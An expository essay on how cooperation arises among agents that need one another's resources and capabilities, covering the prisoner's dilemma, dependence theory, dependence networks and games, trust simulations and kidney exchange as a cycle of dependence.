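# How cooperation arises and lasts among agents that need one another's resources and capabilities

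## The setting: agents that cannot reach their goals alone

Many goals require something that the agent pursuing them does not have. For example, suppose firm A owns a large cluster of computers and wants to predict crop yields, but has no weather records. Firm B has forty years of weather records and wants better storm forecasts, which take more computing power than it can afford. If B gives A a copy of its records, and A runs B's forecasts on the cluster for a few weeks, both firms get what they wanted. But neither cares about the other's project, and helping takes work from B's staff, who must spend days cleaning and copying the records, and computing time that A could have used itself. Each firm would therefore do best if it received the other's help without giving its own. The two shortages explain why an exchange would be useful, but not why it would happen or be repeated.

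In the literature on this problem, an *agent* is a person, organism, firm or program that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and a *goal* is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. A *resource* is something an agent controls and can hand over, such as B's records. A *capability* is an action the agent can perform, such as running a forecast. Resources and capabilities are easy to confuse because either can meet the same need. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of someone who needs to translate a word from English into Portuguese and knows a person who speaks both languages and owns a dictionary. He can ask for the translation or ask to borrow the dictionary. Because translating interrupts the helper's work and lending does not, Sichman and Demazeau assume that performing an action generally burdens a helper more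 than releasing a resource. This is at best a rule of thumb, since a helper who needs the dictionary that afternoon would rather translate the one word. It also matters whether giving a resource uses it up. B still has its records after copying them, but a week on A's cluster is gone once B has used it.

An agent is *self-interested* if it chooses whatever best serves its own goals. The term does not imply malice or greed. For example, a charity that wants to cure a disease is self-interested if it judges every request for its laboratory time by whether granting it brings the cure closer.

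Software agents now run into the same shortages. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes a setting in which AI agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate, while the platform's designer may have little control over the agents' goals. Some of this is already happening. On 14 October 2026, Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that developers increasingly give AI agents their own budgets to buy computing power, live web data and code tools, and that a payment protocol called x402 had carried more than 138 million automatic payments on one blockchain, Base. That count is a poor measure of real trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth about $44 million, and classed 21 percent of them as fictitious and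 64 percent as transfers within linked clusters of accounts. It estimates that the independent trade was worth between about $188,000 and $20.3 million.

### The favour game

A small game models the position of the two firms. Agents A and B each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. The agents choose at the same time, play only once, and cannot commit to a choice beforehand. If both help, each gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If only A helps, A loses 1 and B gains 3. If neither helps, nothing changes. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

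| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A's *best response* to a choice by B is whichever action gives A the highest payoff, given that choice. If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 3 by not helping. If B doesn't help, A gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. Not helping is A's best response in both cases, because helping lowers A's own payoff by 1 and has no influence on B's choice. This holds even if A is unsure what B will do. If B helps with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* − 1 from helping and 3*p* from not helping, so not helping is better by 1 for any *p*. B has the same payoffs, so the same reasoning applies to B.

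A set of choices is an *equilibrium* (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) if no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual help is not an equilibrium, because either agent can move from 2 to 3 by withdrawing. One-sided help is not one either, because the helper can move from −1 to 0 by withdrawing. The only equilibrium is the cell in which neither helps, because an agent that starts helping alone drops from 0 to −1.

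Both agents would still prefer the opposite corner of the table, where each gets 2 instead of 0. Moving from 0, 0 to 2, 2 is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from 0, 0 to −1, 3 is not, because A loses 1, even though the sum of the payoffs rises by 2. Moving from 3, −1 to 2, 2 is not one either, because A, which was receiving help without returning it, loses 1 when the arrangement becomes fair. Unlike an agent starting from 0, A therefore has a reason to resist the change.

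Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story behind the name, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Taking without giving has the highest payoff (3), followed by mutual help (2), mutual refusal (0), and giving without receiving (−1). The order doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a favour has benefit *b* and cost *c*, the four payoffs are *b*, *b* − *c*, 0 and −*c*, which fall in the same order whenever *b* > *c* > 0. A favour worth a thousand times its cost would therefore go undone just as surely as one worth three times its cost. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-agent form of a *social dilemma*, any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.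 Larger groups face a social dilemma when they share a good that nobody can be made to contribute to.

The agents can see that 2 is more than 0, but inside this game neither can make the other's help depend on its own, so being cleverer would not lead them to cooperate. Some evidence from language models supports this. In a set of experiments called CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another in games of this kind and scored the results from 0, where everyone refuses to cooperate, to 1, for full cooperation. With nothing added to the games, the average was 0.072. Recent models consistently refused to cooperate, whether or not their reasoning modes were switched on. Tewolde and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less than others.

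The bleak prediction depends on conditions built into the table. The agents never meet again, and neither can leave to look for a better partner. No third party enforces anything they say to each other, and neither agent counts the other's gain as part of its own. Relaxing one of these conditions may change the best response, even though a favour still takes 1 from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver.

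### Getting in each other's way, or completing each other

The favour game has the payoffs of a conflict, but each agent plays it because the other has something it lacks. In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Jaime Sichman distinguished two views of social life, which Sichman (1998) summarises in *DEPINT*, a paper about a simulation of the same name. On the first view, which he calls utility-based, other agents reduce each agent's autonomy, power and achievements, social life resembles a war of all against all, and the main task is to find conventions and constraints that keep agents from wrecking one another's plans. On the second, which he calls complementarity-based, agents have different skills, so each can achieve more when others are present, and an agent that cannot reach a goal alone may reach it by asking for help.

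One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the other agent gone. Two firms that need the same machine at the same hour would each be better off without the other. In the favour game, an agent without a partner gets 0. With a partner, it can still guarantee itself at least 0 by never helping, and it may get 2 or 3. It can end up worse off than it would be alone only if it chooses to help. But a prisoner's dilemma can also describe pure interference. Two boats that overfish one lake may well have payoffs in the same order as those in the table, and each captain would be glad to have the lake to himself. The order of the payoffs therefore does not show which kind of situation the agents are in.

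Sichman associates game theory with interference, which is a little unfair because the favour game is ordinary game theory and concerns complementary agents. The criticism applies better to how game theorists usually work than to their mathematics. They usually start from a table that already lists the players and what each can do for the other. When agents come and go, have different skills and know only partly about one another, someone has to discover what belongs in that table. Firm A must learn that firm B exists, has weather records and is short of computing power before there is any game to play.

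An agent that can't reach its goal alone has to find out who can supply what it lacks, and then consider why that agent should agree to help. Engineers often avoid the second problem by giving every agent the same goal. The owner of a fleet of warehouse robots can do this, but it isn't possible when the agents belong to different owners. If the other agent does agree to an exchange, something also has to stop it from taking what it receives and withholding what it promised.

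Dependence theory, which grew out of *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992), looks at cooperation from the side of the agent in need. According to Sichman and Demazeau, it starts from two problems: why an autonomous agent enters into social interaction at all, and how it gets other agents to take up its problem. The theory answers the first with dependence and the second with power, which is the same relation seen from the other side, because if A depends on B then B has power over A. B's ability to help A therefore also gives B power over A, though less if A has something B needs in return. Dependence may run in one direction or both, and two agents that depend on each other may do so for the same goal or for different ones.

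### Needing help, having a reason to give it, and being able to rely on it

A's need for B is not enough to make B help A. *Strategic Social Planning* (Miceli and Cesta, 1993) illustrates this with an example. The e-mail server at a research centre is down. John wants to send a message and cannot restart the server, but his colleague Carol can.

John's need for Carol's help depends on his goal and on what each of them can do. As Sichman and Demazeau point out, such relations hold whether or not the agents are aware of them. John may not know that Carol could help, and Carol may not know that anyone is waiting for help. We also can't infer her motives from his need.

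Miceli and Cesta describe several reasons Carol might have for restarting the server. She may intend to do it anyway because she has e-mail of her own to send, in which case John need only wait. She may be benevolent, meaning that she takes up a goal because John has it. She might do so out of personal kindness, because restarting the server is part of her job, or because there is a norm of helping in such cases, including the norm of returning past favours. If none of these applies, John can look for something Carol needs from him, such as help with a translation she has to get done, since he knows ancient Greek and she does not.

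John can offer to translate the Greek for Carol, but the offer only works if she believes that she depends on him for the translation and that restarting the server is a way to get it. The two tasks are unrelated, so John has to create the link himself, by promising to translate if she restarts the server or threatening not to if she refuses. Miceli and Cesta add that the two needs must be comparable, and so must the effort each agent puts in. John would not want to offer a week of translation in exchange for five minutes of work on the server.

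Suppose Carol accepts and restarts the server. John now has his e-mail, so the translation would take effort and bring him nothing he lacks. This is the favour game played in turns, and the agents still do not cooperate. The agent who moves second saves 1 by doing nothing, whatever the first has done. The agent who moves first can work this out and does not start. John's threat is more credible than his promise, because he loses nothing by refusing to translate, whereas he loses 1 by keeping his word. But the threat gives Carol a reason to help only if she expects him to translate once she has done her part, so it is worth no more than the promise.

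If Carol needs the server herself, John can also count on her help without offering anything in return, for as long as her need lasts. They don't have to make a bargain, so there is no promise to break. But John can't control when she helps, and if she finishes her correspondence before the next breakdown, she will stop helping.

Much of the early work on dependence excludes reliance by assumption. The agents in Sichman's simulation follow a principle of non-benevolence, under which each decides for itself whether to cooperate. They also follow a principle of sincerity, under which they do not try to exploit one another or knowingly pass on false information. This second principle lets Sichman study how agents find partners without modelling fraud, but it leaves out cases where an agent makes a sincere promise and later has reason to break it. John may mean his promise when he makes it, then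 find that the translation no longer suits him once the server is running and his own deadline is approaching. Sincere agents can also be wrong about what others are able to do, so Sichman's protocol for forming coalitions includes a revision message for when one agent has asked another for something it cannot perform.

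## Working out who depends on whom

Before John can offer anyone a translation, he has to find out who can restart the server and which of those people need help with ancient Greek. Dependence theory describes this kind of reasoning precisely enough for a program to carry it out. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Amedeo Cesta, Rosaria Conte and Maria Miceli developed it in Rome in the early 1990s. In *Foundations for Interaction* (1993), Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues argued that explaining why agents pursue social goals requires a theory of how they depend on one another.

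The central definition has four conditions. As Miceli and Cesta restate it, A depends on B for an action *a* and a goal *p* if:

- A has the goal *p*;
- A cannot perform *a*;
- B can perform *a*;
- *p* will eventually come about if B performs *a*.

The definition does not include B's own goals, but they matter once A knows that it depends on B. If A believes that it needs B to perform *a*, A acquires the goal that B perform *a*. An autonomous agent performs an action only if it wants to, so A also acquires the goal that B *want* to perform *a*. The theory thus connects why agents interact with how they get help. A approaches B because A lacks something, and to get B's help it has to look for something that B lacks.

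### What an agent records about the others

Sichman and Demazeau turned the theory into a procedure. Each agent keeps a private record of the others, with one entry per agent that lists its goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and its plans. A plan is a goal, a sequence of actions that achieves it and the resources each action uses.

Sichman and Demazeau added plans to the 1992 theory because what an agent lacks depends on how it intends to reach its goal. For example, firm A might predict crop yields from either weather records or satellite images. It needs firm B only if it uses the records.

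Agents fill in their records from messages, observation and inference. If an agent learns that someone was born in Brazil, it may infer that the person speaks Portuguese, which could be wrong if the person left as a baby. Sichman and Demazeau assume that agents know their own goals and abilities perfectly but may be mistaken about everyone else's.

An agent checks its plans for a goal to find out whether it needs help. It is autonomous with respect to actions if at least one plan contains only actions it can perform, and autonomous with respect to resources if at least one plan uses only resources it controls. Sichman and Demazeau call an agent fully autonomous if it passes both tests. As written, this definition has a gap, because it doesn't require the same plan to pass both. Suppose firm A can do all the work in the weather plan but has no records, and owns all the images for the satellite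 plan but has nobody who can read them. It passes both tests but cannot complete either plan.

The gap matters little in practice because Sichman and Demazeau leave resources out of the rest of the procedure. They consider translating a word a greater burden than lending a dictionary. Because they do not treat trading an action for a resource as symmetrical, they define two-way dependence only for actions. Their definitions therefore do not cover the two firms' exchange of weather records for forecasts.

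If we ignore resources, an agent can stand in one of four relations to a goal. It may not have the goal, or it may have the goal but no plan for it. An agent that has plans for the goal is autonomous if it can perform every action in at least one of them, and dependent if every plan includes an action it cannot perform. A dependent agent depends on another agent B if B can perform at least one of these missing actions.

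The agent then checks whether B also depends on it. If B does not, the dependence is *unilateral*. If the two need each other for the same goal, it is *mutual*. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (Sichman and Demazeau, 1995) gives the example of a doctoral student who cannot register without an adviser's signature. The adviser also wants the student registered, because the research team needs the student's help. If the two agents need each other for different goals, as John and Carol do, the dependence is *reciprocal*.

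### Six situations, and whom to ask first

A first runs the calculation with its own plans. If it finds that the two agents need each other, it runs the calculation again with the plans it believes B has, because B may not see the same dependence. Sichman and Demazeau call a dependence *locally believed* if A finds it only with its own plans, and *mutually believed* if A finds it both times. The second name is a little misleading, because A only believes that B would reach the same conclusion and has not asked B.

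This gives six possible situations between a dependent agent A and another agent B.

| Situation | What A concludes | Order of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual, mutually believed | They need each other for the same goal, and B can see it | First |
| Mutual, locally believed | They need each other for the same goal, but B may not see it | Next (tied) |
| Reciprocal, mutually believed | They need each other for different goals, and B can see it | Next (tied) |
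| Reciprocal, locally believed | They need each other for different goals, but B may not see it | After these |
| Unilateral | A needs B, but B needs nothing from A | Last |
| Independence | B cannot supply what A's plans lack | Never |

The order reflects two difficulties in getting B to agree. If B does not see that it needs A, A has to spend time convincing it. If the two agents have different goals, one of them has to help first and may get nothing back. If B shares A's goal, it has less reason to fear this, since A wants the same result. The two tied situations have one difficulty each, and Sichman and Demazeau rank neither above the other.

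B refuses A's proposal if it does not have the goal A offers to help with, or if it can achieve that goal alone. If B has the goal but no plan for it, B accepts, because A's plan makes the goal achievable. If B has a plan but depends on others to carry it out, it works out whom it would have approached and accepts only if A is among them.

### A researcher who cannot typeset her paper

Sichman and Demazeau built two programs based on this procedure. DEPNET simulates small societies. DEPINT lets agents enter and leave at any time and propose coalitions, which here are agreements between two agents to carry out a plan. An agent entering DEPINT tells all the others its goals, abilities and plans, and they reply with theirs. The new agent can then send each request for help to a likely partner instead of announcing it to all of them.

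Sichman demonstrates DEPINT with a research laboratory. He numbers the researchers, but here they are called Ana, Bruno, Clara, Davi and Elisa. Ana works on multi-agent systems. Her goals are to review a paper on programming (importance 10), write a paper on multi-agent systems (20), and write another connecting them with social simulation (30). She can do the review alone. But both of her own papers have to be typeset in LaTeX, which she cannot use, and the second also needs a section on simulation that she cannot write.

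At first Ana is the only agent present. Neither paper is achievable, so she chooses the review, although it matters least to her. Then Bruno, who works on telecommunications, and Clara, who works on signal processing, join the laboratory. Both know LaTeX, so the paper on multi-agent systems now counts as achievable. Ana chooses it and asks Bruno to typeset it.

Bruno refuses because Ana has offered nothing in return. He can write and typeset his own paper, and the reviews he needs help with are on signal processing and software engineering, which Ana knows nothing about. Clara refuses for the same reason. Ana has no one left to ask and no other plan, so she drops the paper and goes back to the review. In this system, a goal is "achievable" if somebody has the missing skills, whether or not they are willing to use them.

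Bruno has a signal-processing paper to review and Clara has one on telecommunications, and each can do the other's review. Both have plans for both reviews, so each can see that the other also recognizes the possible exchange. Their dependence is reciprocal and mutually believed, and Sichman expects them to trade.

Next Davi arrives. He is a young researcher who knows LaTeX and also wants a paper on multi-agent systems, but has no plan for writing one. A *dependence network* lists an agent's goals, what it lacks for each, and who could supply it. Ana's network now looks like this:

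```
Ana
├─ review a programming paper (10)
│    └─ can do it alone
├─ write a paper on multi-agent systems (20)
│    └─ lacks typesetting ............ Bruno, Clara, Davi
└─ write a paper on agents and simulation (30)
     ├─ lacks a simulation section ... nobody
     └─ lacks typesetting ............ Bruno, Clara, Davi
```

According to Ana's plan, Davi needs her to write the section on multi-agent systems and she needs him to typeset it. Davi has no plans in which she could find the same dependence, so it is mutual but only locally believed. She still asks him before Bruno and Clara, because her dependence on them is unilateral. He accepts because he has no plan of his own. Two people in the laboratory could already typeset, so Davi's arrival did not add a new skill, but it meant that someone with that skill now needed Ana.

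In the last scene, Bruno, Clara and Davi have left, and Elisa, who works on social simulation, has arrived. Ana wrongly infers that Elisa can write the simulation section and use LaTeX. Her most important goal now appears achievable, so she proposes the joint paper. Elisa replies that she cannot write the section. Ana deletes the false belief, finds no other way to get either paper written, and returns to the review again.

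### Choosing partners by dependence or by trust

Ana never asks whether Davi is good at typesetting. In 2023, Falcone and Sapienza ran simulations for *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* to see how far doubts about ability should limit agents' choice of partners.

Six agents shared a table and 32 blocks of different shapes, colours and weights. Each agent started with five blocks, which left only two unclaimed. Three agents could move cylinders and cones, and the other three could move cubes and spheres. All six had the same goal, to put a stack of two blue blocks and two light blocks on the table, but each had to achieve it for itself. An agent that lacked a block, a plan or the ability to move something looked on a shared noticeboard for another agent that could help and needed something in return. If it found nobody, it posted its own request. An agent scored one point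 for each block it wanted on the table, one for completing the stack and one for completing the whole goal, for a maximum of six.

Trust in these simulations means only an estimate of competence. An agent with *s* past successes and *f* failures has an estimated chance of success of (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). This is one half for a newcomer, and two thirds after three successes and one failure. Each agent has a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and refuses to deal with anyone whose estimated chance of success is below it.

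In the first experiment, agents approached acceptable partners in order of trust until one agreed. In the second, they could use another agent's help only once and picked at random among acceptable partners. The third kept these restrictions but fixed the competence of three agents at 0.4 and that of the other three at 0.9. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Experiment | Threshold | Score (of 6) | Tasks delegated | Delegated tasks that succeeded |
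|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 18% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 6% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 13% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 9% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 22% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.57 | 7% | 78% |

In the first experiment the least choosy agents scored about 9 percent more than the choosiest. Their partners failed nearly half the time, but they delegated so much more that they got successful help with about 17 tasks in every 100, compared with about 5 for the choosiest agents. The rules favoured them because an agent lost only time when an attempt failed, and it could try again. All agents also asked their most trusted partners first, so a less choosy agent made the same first requests as a choosier one and had more partners to turn to if those partners refused.

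Choosier agents did better in the other two experiments, but only by 0.04 and 0.02 points on a six-point scale. Falcone and Sapienza describe the effect as small. I would not expect the first result to hold where a bad partner can ruin or steal the materials, and no agent in these simulations acted in bad faith.

The simulations also do not show how much agents gain from reasoning about dependence, because every agent reasoned about it. Falcone and Sapienza conclude that in such a world agents benefit more from having skills that others need than from being seen as trustworthy. But they compared agents by how choosy they were about partners, and did not report how well the trusted agents did.

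### Possible helpers and willing ones

The strongest criticism of the procedure is about what it counts as dependence. In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) rewrote an early version in a formal specification language and found that it often identified only a possibility of help. If A has one plan for a goal that needs B and another that needs C, A counts as depending on both, although it needs only one of them. d'Inverno and Luck proposed that A should count as depending on B only if every plan A has for the goal includes something that B can do and A cannot.

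Even the stricter definition includes too many dependences, because it ignores replacements. Ana's only plan for her paper on multi-agent systems requires typesetting, so under this definition she still depends on Bruno, Clara and Davi alike, although any one of them would do. How easily an agent can replace a partner also affects that partner's bargaining power.

The procedure can also miss exchanges that would benefit both sides. Suppose A and B each have a task that they could do alone with 2 units of effort, but that the other could do with 1. Swapping tasks would save each of them 1 unit, but neither would look for a partner because both are autonomous. As d'Inverno and Luck point out, an agent may sensibly involve others in work it could do alone, for instance to save effort. Falcone and Sapienza's definition covers some of these cases, since it includes resources that A has but that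 suit the task less well than B's.

Agents also have to know a great deal about one another. d'Inverno and Luck call it "untenable" to require complete and correct knowledge of other agents' plans, since an agent can only infer those plans from what others do. Sichman and Demazeau's later work allows for mistaken beliefs, but some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. Ana overestimated Elisa, so she made a proposal and received a correction, but if she had underestimated Elisa, she would never have asked. In one such case from Sichman and Demazeau's 1995 paper, A needs B but does not know that B can help, and B has no reason to contact A because it can reach the goal alone, so the two may never discover that B could have helped.

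The corrections depend on agents being honest. When reports conflict, an agent in this system gives most weight to what another agent says about itself, then to its own inferences, then to its own observations, and least to what third parties say. This ranking is reasonable if everyone is sincere, but it means that a liar's claims about its own abilities override the evidence against them. Sichman and Demazeau note that an agent might claim a skill it does not have to gain power over others.

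Agents may also have reasons to misreport their needs. Miceli and Cesta describe an "exploiter" who hides his need for help to avoid owing a favour or looking incompetent, and a seeker of benevolence who exaggerates his helplessness. DEPINT could not handle either of them, because it relies on agents announcing their goals and abilities truthfully when they arrive.

Even with honest agents and accurate records, the procedure does not establish that an agent gains by agreeing. Agents assign importance to goals and costs to actions, but they use these numbers to choose among their own goals and plans. When B decides whether to accept a proposal, it does not compare the cost of helping with the value of what it will get. *Dependence in games and dependence games* approaches dependence through game theory, where such comparisons are central.

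Bruno and Clara's exchange of reviews has the same structure as the favour game if writing a review lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the only equilibrium is that neither writes one. Sichman and Demazeau see part of this problem when they say that one agent will have to help first. d'Inverno and Luck's answer, that the two can act at the same time, does not solve it, because the agents in the favour game already do.

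Ana and Davi are in a better position. Suppose the finished paper adds 3 to each person's payoff, doing their share of the work subtracts 1, and there is no paper unless both do their part. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Davi typesets | Davi does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Ana does not write** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ana expects Davi to typeset, she writes, because she gets 2 by writing and 0 by not writing. The same holds for Davi, so working together is an equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither wants to work alone. Each needs some confidence that the other will do their part, but neither can gain by letting the other down. This supports Sichman and Demazeau's decision to rank mutual dependence above reciprocal dependence when B can see both equally well.

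The advantage lasts only while both contributions are indispensable, and their definition does not require this. If Clara would typeset the paper whenever Davi didn't, he could leave the work to her and still get the paper he wanted.

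## Cycles of dependence and the exchanges they allow

Sichman and Demazeau's procedure can show Bruno and Clara that they could exchange reviews, but not whether either of them would go through with it. In their 2010 conference paper *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini redefined dependence in terms of payoffs to fill this gap.

Grossi and Turrini start from an *outcome*, which consists of one action by every agent. In a given outcome, agent *i* depends on agent *j* if *j*'s action is the best *j* could do for *i*, given what everyone else is doing. This is the definition of a best response, except that the action is best for *i* rather than for *j*. If *i* and *j* are the same agent, the action is an ordinary best response, and they say that the agent depends on itself. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every agent in it depends on itself.

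The favour game has four outcomes.

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | A depends on | B depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2, 2 | B | A |
| Only A helps | −1, 3 | nobody | A and itself |
| Only B helps | 3, −1 | B and itself | nobody |
| Neither helps | 0, 0 | itself | itself |

If only A helps, both agents are doing the best they can for B, A by helping and B by refusing, and neither is acting in A's interest. If both help, each is acting in the other's interest and against its own.

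A *dependence cycle* is a list of different agents in which each depends on the next and the last depends on the first. An agent that depends on itself forms a cycle of one. An outcome is *reciprocal* if all the agents can be divided into separate groups that each form a cycle. Mutual help is reciprocal because A and B form a cycle of two. Mutual refusal is trivially reciprocal because each agent forms a cycle of one. The two one-sided outcomes are not reciprocal because the helper depends on nobody.

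An outcome can be reciprocal without reciprocal dependence, which requires two agents with different goals. Ana and Davi share a goal, but the outcome in which both work on their paper is also reciprocal. In that outcome, each also depends on themselves, forming a cycle of one, because working maximizes their own payoff. Bruno and Clara's exchange has no cycles of one, so it is harder to keep going.

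Cycles can also include more than two agents. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. As before, each agent loses 1 by helping and gains 3 by being helped. No two of them could make a worthwhile exchange, but if all three help, each has a net gain of 2.

### Trading control of actions

Grossi and Turrini's first theorem connects cycles to equilibria. Imagine that the agents trade control of their actions but keep their own payoffs. Let μ be a rule that assigns each agent's action to exactly one agent, so that agent *i* now chooses what agent μ(*i*) does. Call the original game *G* and the new one *G*(μ). For any outcome σ:

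σ is reciprocal in *G* ⇔ there is some μ for which σ is an equilibrium of *G*(μ)

An outcome σ is reciprocal exactly when some trade of control would make it an equilibrium. If each agent in a cycle is given control of the next agent's action, that action is already the best one for its new controller, so no agent wants to change it. Conversely, if σ is an equilibrium after a trade, each agent depends on the agent whose action it now controls. Any such trade splits the agents into separate cycles, so σ is reciprocal.

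In the favour game, the trade lets A decide whether B helps and B decide whether A helps.

| | B makes A help | B makes A refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes B help** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **A makes B refuse** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A gains 3 by making B help, whatever B makes A do, and B likewise gains 3 by making A help. Mutual help is now the only equilibrium, although the payoff for each outcome is unchanged.

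Grossi and Turrini illustrate the theorem with a puzzle from the logician Rohit Parikh. Bill's horse runs at 30 miles per hour and Joe's at 35. A passerby offers $100 to the owner of whichever horse is slower to reach a tree. Each man holds his horse back until both are standing still. A second passerby suggests that they swap horses. Each man now rides as fast as he can, because he wants his own horse to come second.

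The swap gets the race finished, but it does not make both men better off. Joe's horse is faster, so Bill collects the $100 and Joe gets nothing, as he did when nobody moved. The theorem shows that an outcome would be stable after a trade of control, but it does not show that everyone has a reason to make the trade.

The gap can be even worse, because an action counts as "best" even when the alternatives are equally good. Suppose A can help B but B can do nothing for A. B's inaction is then trivially the best B can do for A, so the outcome in which A helps is reciprocal, even though A loses 1 and gets nothing. Turrini (2011), in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence*, notes that one could use a strict definition of a best response, which would exclude ties. He and Grossi instead dealt with bad trades by comparing them with what the agents could arrange otherwise.

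### Agreements that no group would leave

Grossi and Turrini define an *agreement* as a reciprocal outcome together with a trade of control that makes it an equilibrium. From here on they mostly use a stricter notion of dependence, under which *j*'s action must be best for *i* whatever all the other agents do. Helping in the favour game meets this condition because it always adds 3 to the other agent's payoff. The game therefore has two agreements, one in which the agents trade control and both help, and one in which they keep control and both refuse.

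An agreement is *dominated* if some group could make an agreement among its own members that leaves each of them better off, whatever the remaining agents agree to. The agreement to refuse is dominated because A and B can move from 0 to 2 by trading control. The agreement to help is not dominated, because an agent that takes back control of its own action can expect only 0. A's unrewarded favour is dominated, because A does better by keeping control and refusing.

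The second theorem states that an agreement is undominated exactly when its outcome is in the core of what Grossi and Turrini call the *dependence game*. The core consists of the outcomes that no group could leave and make all its members better off. In the dependence game, a group can bring about an outcome only through agreements of the kind just described. If DEP(*G*) is the set of undominated agreements in *G*, then for every agreement (σ, μ):

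(σ, μ) ∈ DEP(*G*) ⇔ σ ∈ core of the dependence game of *G*

Much of the proof matches one definition to the other, since the dependence game is itself built from agreements. The result is still useful because it gives dependence theory a standard test of which exchanges would be stable, and in the favour game only mutual help passes that test.

In Grossi and Turrini's more complicated example, three jurors all want a defendant found guilty, but each would rather leave the guilty votes to the others. A juror's payoff depends on their own vote and on the total number of guilty votes.

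| Guilty votes | Payoff for voting guilty | Payoff for voting not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

If all three jurors vote not guilty, each gets 1. A juror who switches alone drops to 0, so this is an equilibrium. But any two jurors can do better by trading control of their votes. Each makes the other vote guilty, and both get 3 if the third juror also votes guilty and 2 if not.

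Grossi and Turrini also claim, incorrectly, that voting not guilty is best for a juror whatever the others do. Under their payoffs, a juror who expects exactly one of the others to vote guilty gets 2 by voting guilty and 1 by voting not guilty. Turrini acknowledges in a footnote to his thesis that voting not guilty is not dominant. The improvement available to two jurors does not depend on the incorrect claim.

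All three jurors could also form a cycle, in which each controls the next one's vote, and get 3 each. But if two of them trade votes without the third, the third gets 4 by voting not guilty, so each juror has a reason to stay out. *Dependence in games and dependence games* covers this case with *partial agreements*, in which some agents trade control and the rest do as they like. The two jurors' partial agreement is undominated, even by the agreement among all three. Once the third juror has settled on not guilty, the other two do not need to trade, because each would rather vote guilty than let the defendant go. The theory does not determine which juror will be left out.

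### When nobody can hand over control

The horsemen physically swap horses, so Bill cannot hold his horse back once Joe is riding it. In the favour game, B can only promise to let A decide whether B helps. B still carries out the action, and the original payoffs still give it a reason to refuse. The theorem identifies an exchange worth making, but the agents have no reason to keep to it unless something enforces it, such as a contract with penalties.

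The trade also requires each agent to give up control of all its actions. Turrini points out that agents with many possible actions would not want to do this to get one favour. Firm A might let firm B schedule a few weeks of computing, but not run the whole cluster. Turrini also notes that the theory does not cover an agent that needs two others to act jointly, since each dependence runs from one agent to one other.

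In some games the stricter definition rules out no outcomes. Suppose Ana and Davi can each write in LaTeX or in Word, and each gets 1 if they choose the same program and 0 if they don't. Neither of Davi's choices is best for Ana regardless of what she chooses, and the same is true with the roles reversed, so neither depends on the other in the strict sense and no agreement is possible. Groups in the dependence game can act only through agreements, so no group can reject any outcome, and all four outcomes are in the core, including the two in which the programs don't match. The weaker definition, which holds the other agent's choice fixed, excludes the mismatches but gives no reason to pick one program over the other.

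An exchange that serves both parties may still be one that everyone else should want to prevent. Turrini takes an example from Patricia Highsmith's novel *Strangers on a Train*, in which a man proposes to a stranger that each kill the person the other wants dead, so that neither killer has a motive. In Turrini's payoffs, each man gets 2 if neither kills and 8 if both do. If only one kills, he gets 1 and the other gets 9. This is a favour game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 7, and the exchange of murders is an undominated agreement. Turrini makes the same point about companies that agree to keep their prices high, whose customers, like the murder victims, are not part of the cycle.

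### Kidney exchange

Hospitals arrange cycles of dependence when they exchange kidneys. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but whose blood type or tissue is incompatible. According to Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Chains and Reneging*, this is true of a third of American patients with kidney failure who have a potential living donor. If two patients each have a donor who suits the other, they can exchange donors. Three or more patient-donor pairs can do the same in a loop.

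We can treat each patient-donor pair as a single agent whose goal is a kidney for the patient. Each pair then faces something close to the favour game, because it gains a lot if another pair's donor gives its patient a kidney and loses something when its own donor has surgery. A pair that considered only these gains and losses would do best if its patient received a kidney and its donor then backed out.

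The team behind the first successful exchange therefore recommended operating on all the donors at the same time. When all the donors are under anaesthetic together, none can refuse after their own patient has received a kidney. A donor can refuse beforehand, but the surgeons can then call off the exchange before anyone has given anything. In the favour game, acting at the same time does not help the agents, because neither sees the other's choice and one can be left helping alone. Simultaneous surgery removes the two one-sided outcomes, so the pairs are left with either mutual help or no exchange, and each pair does better by taking part.

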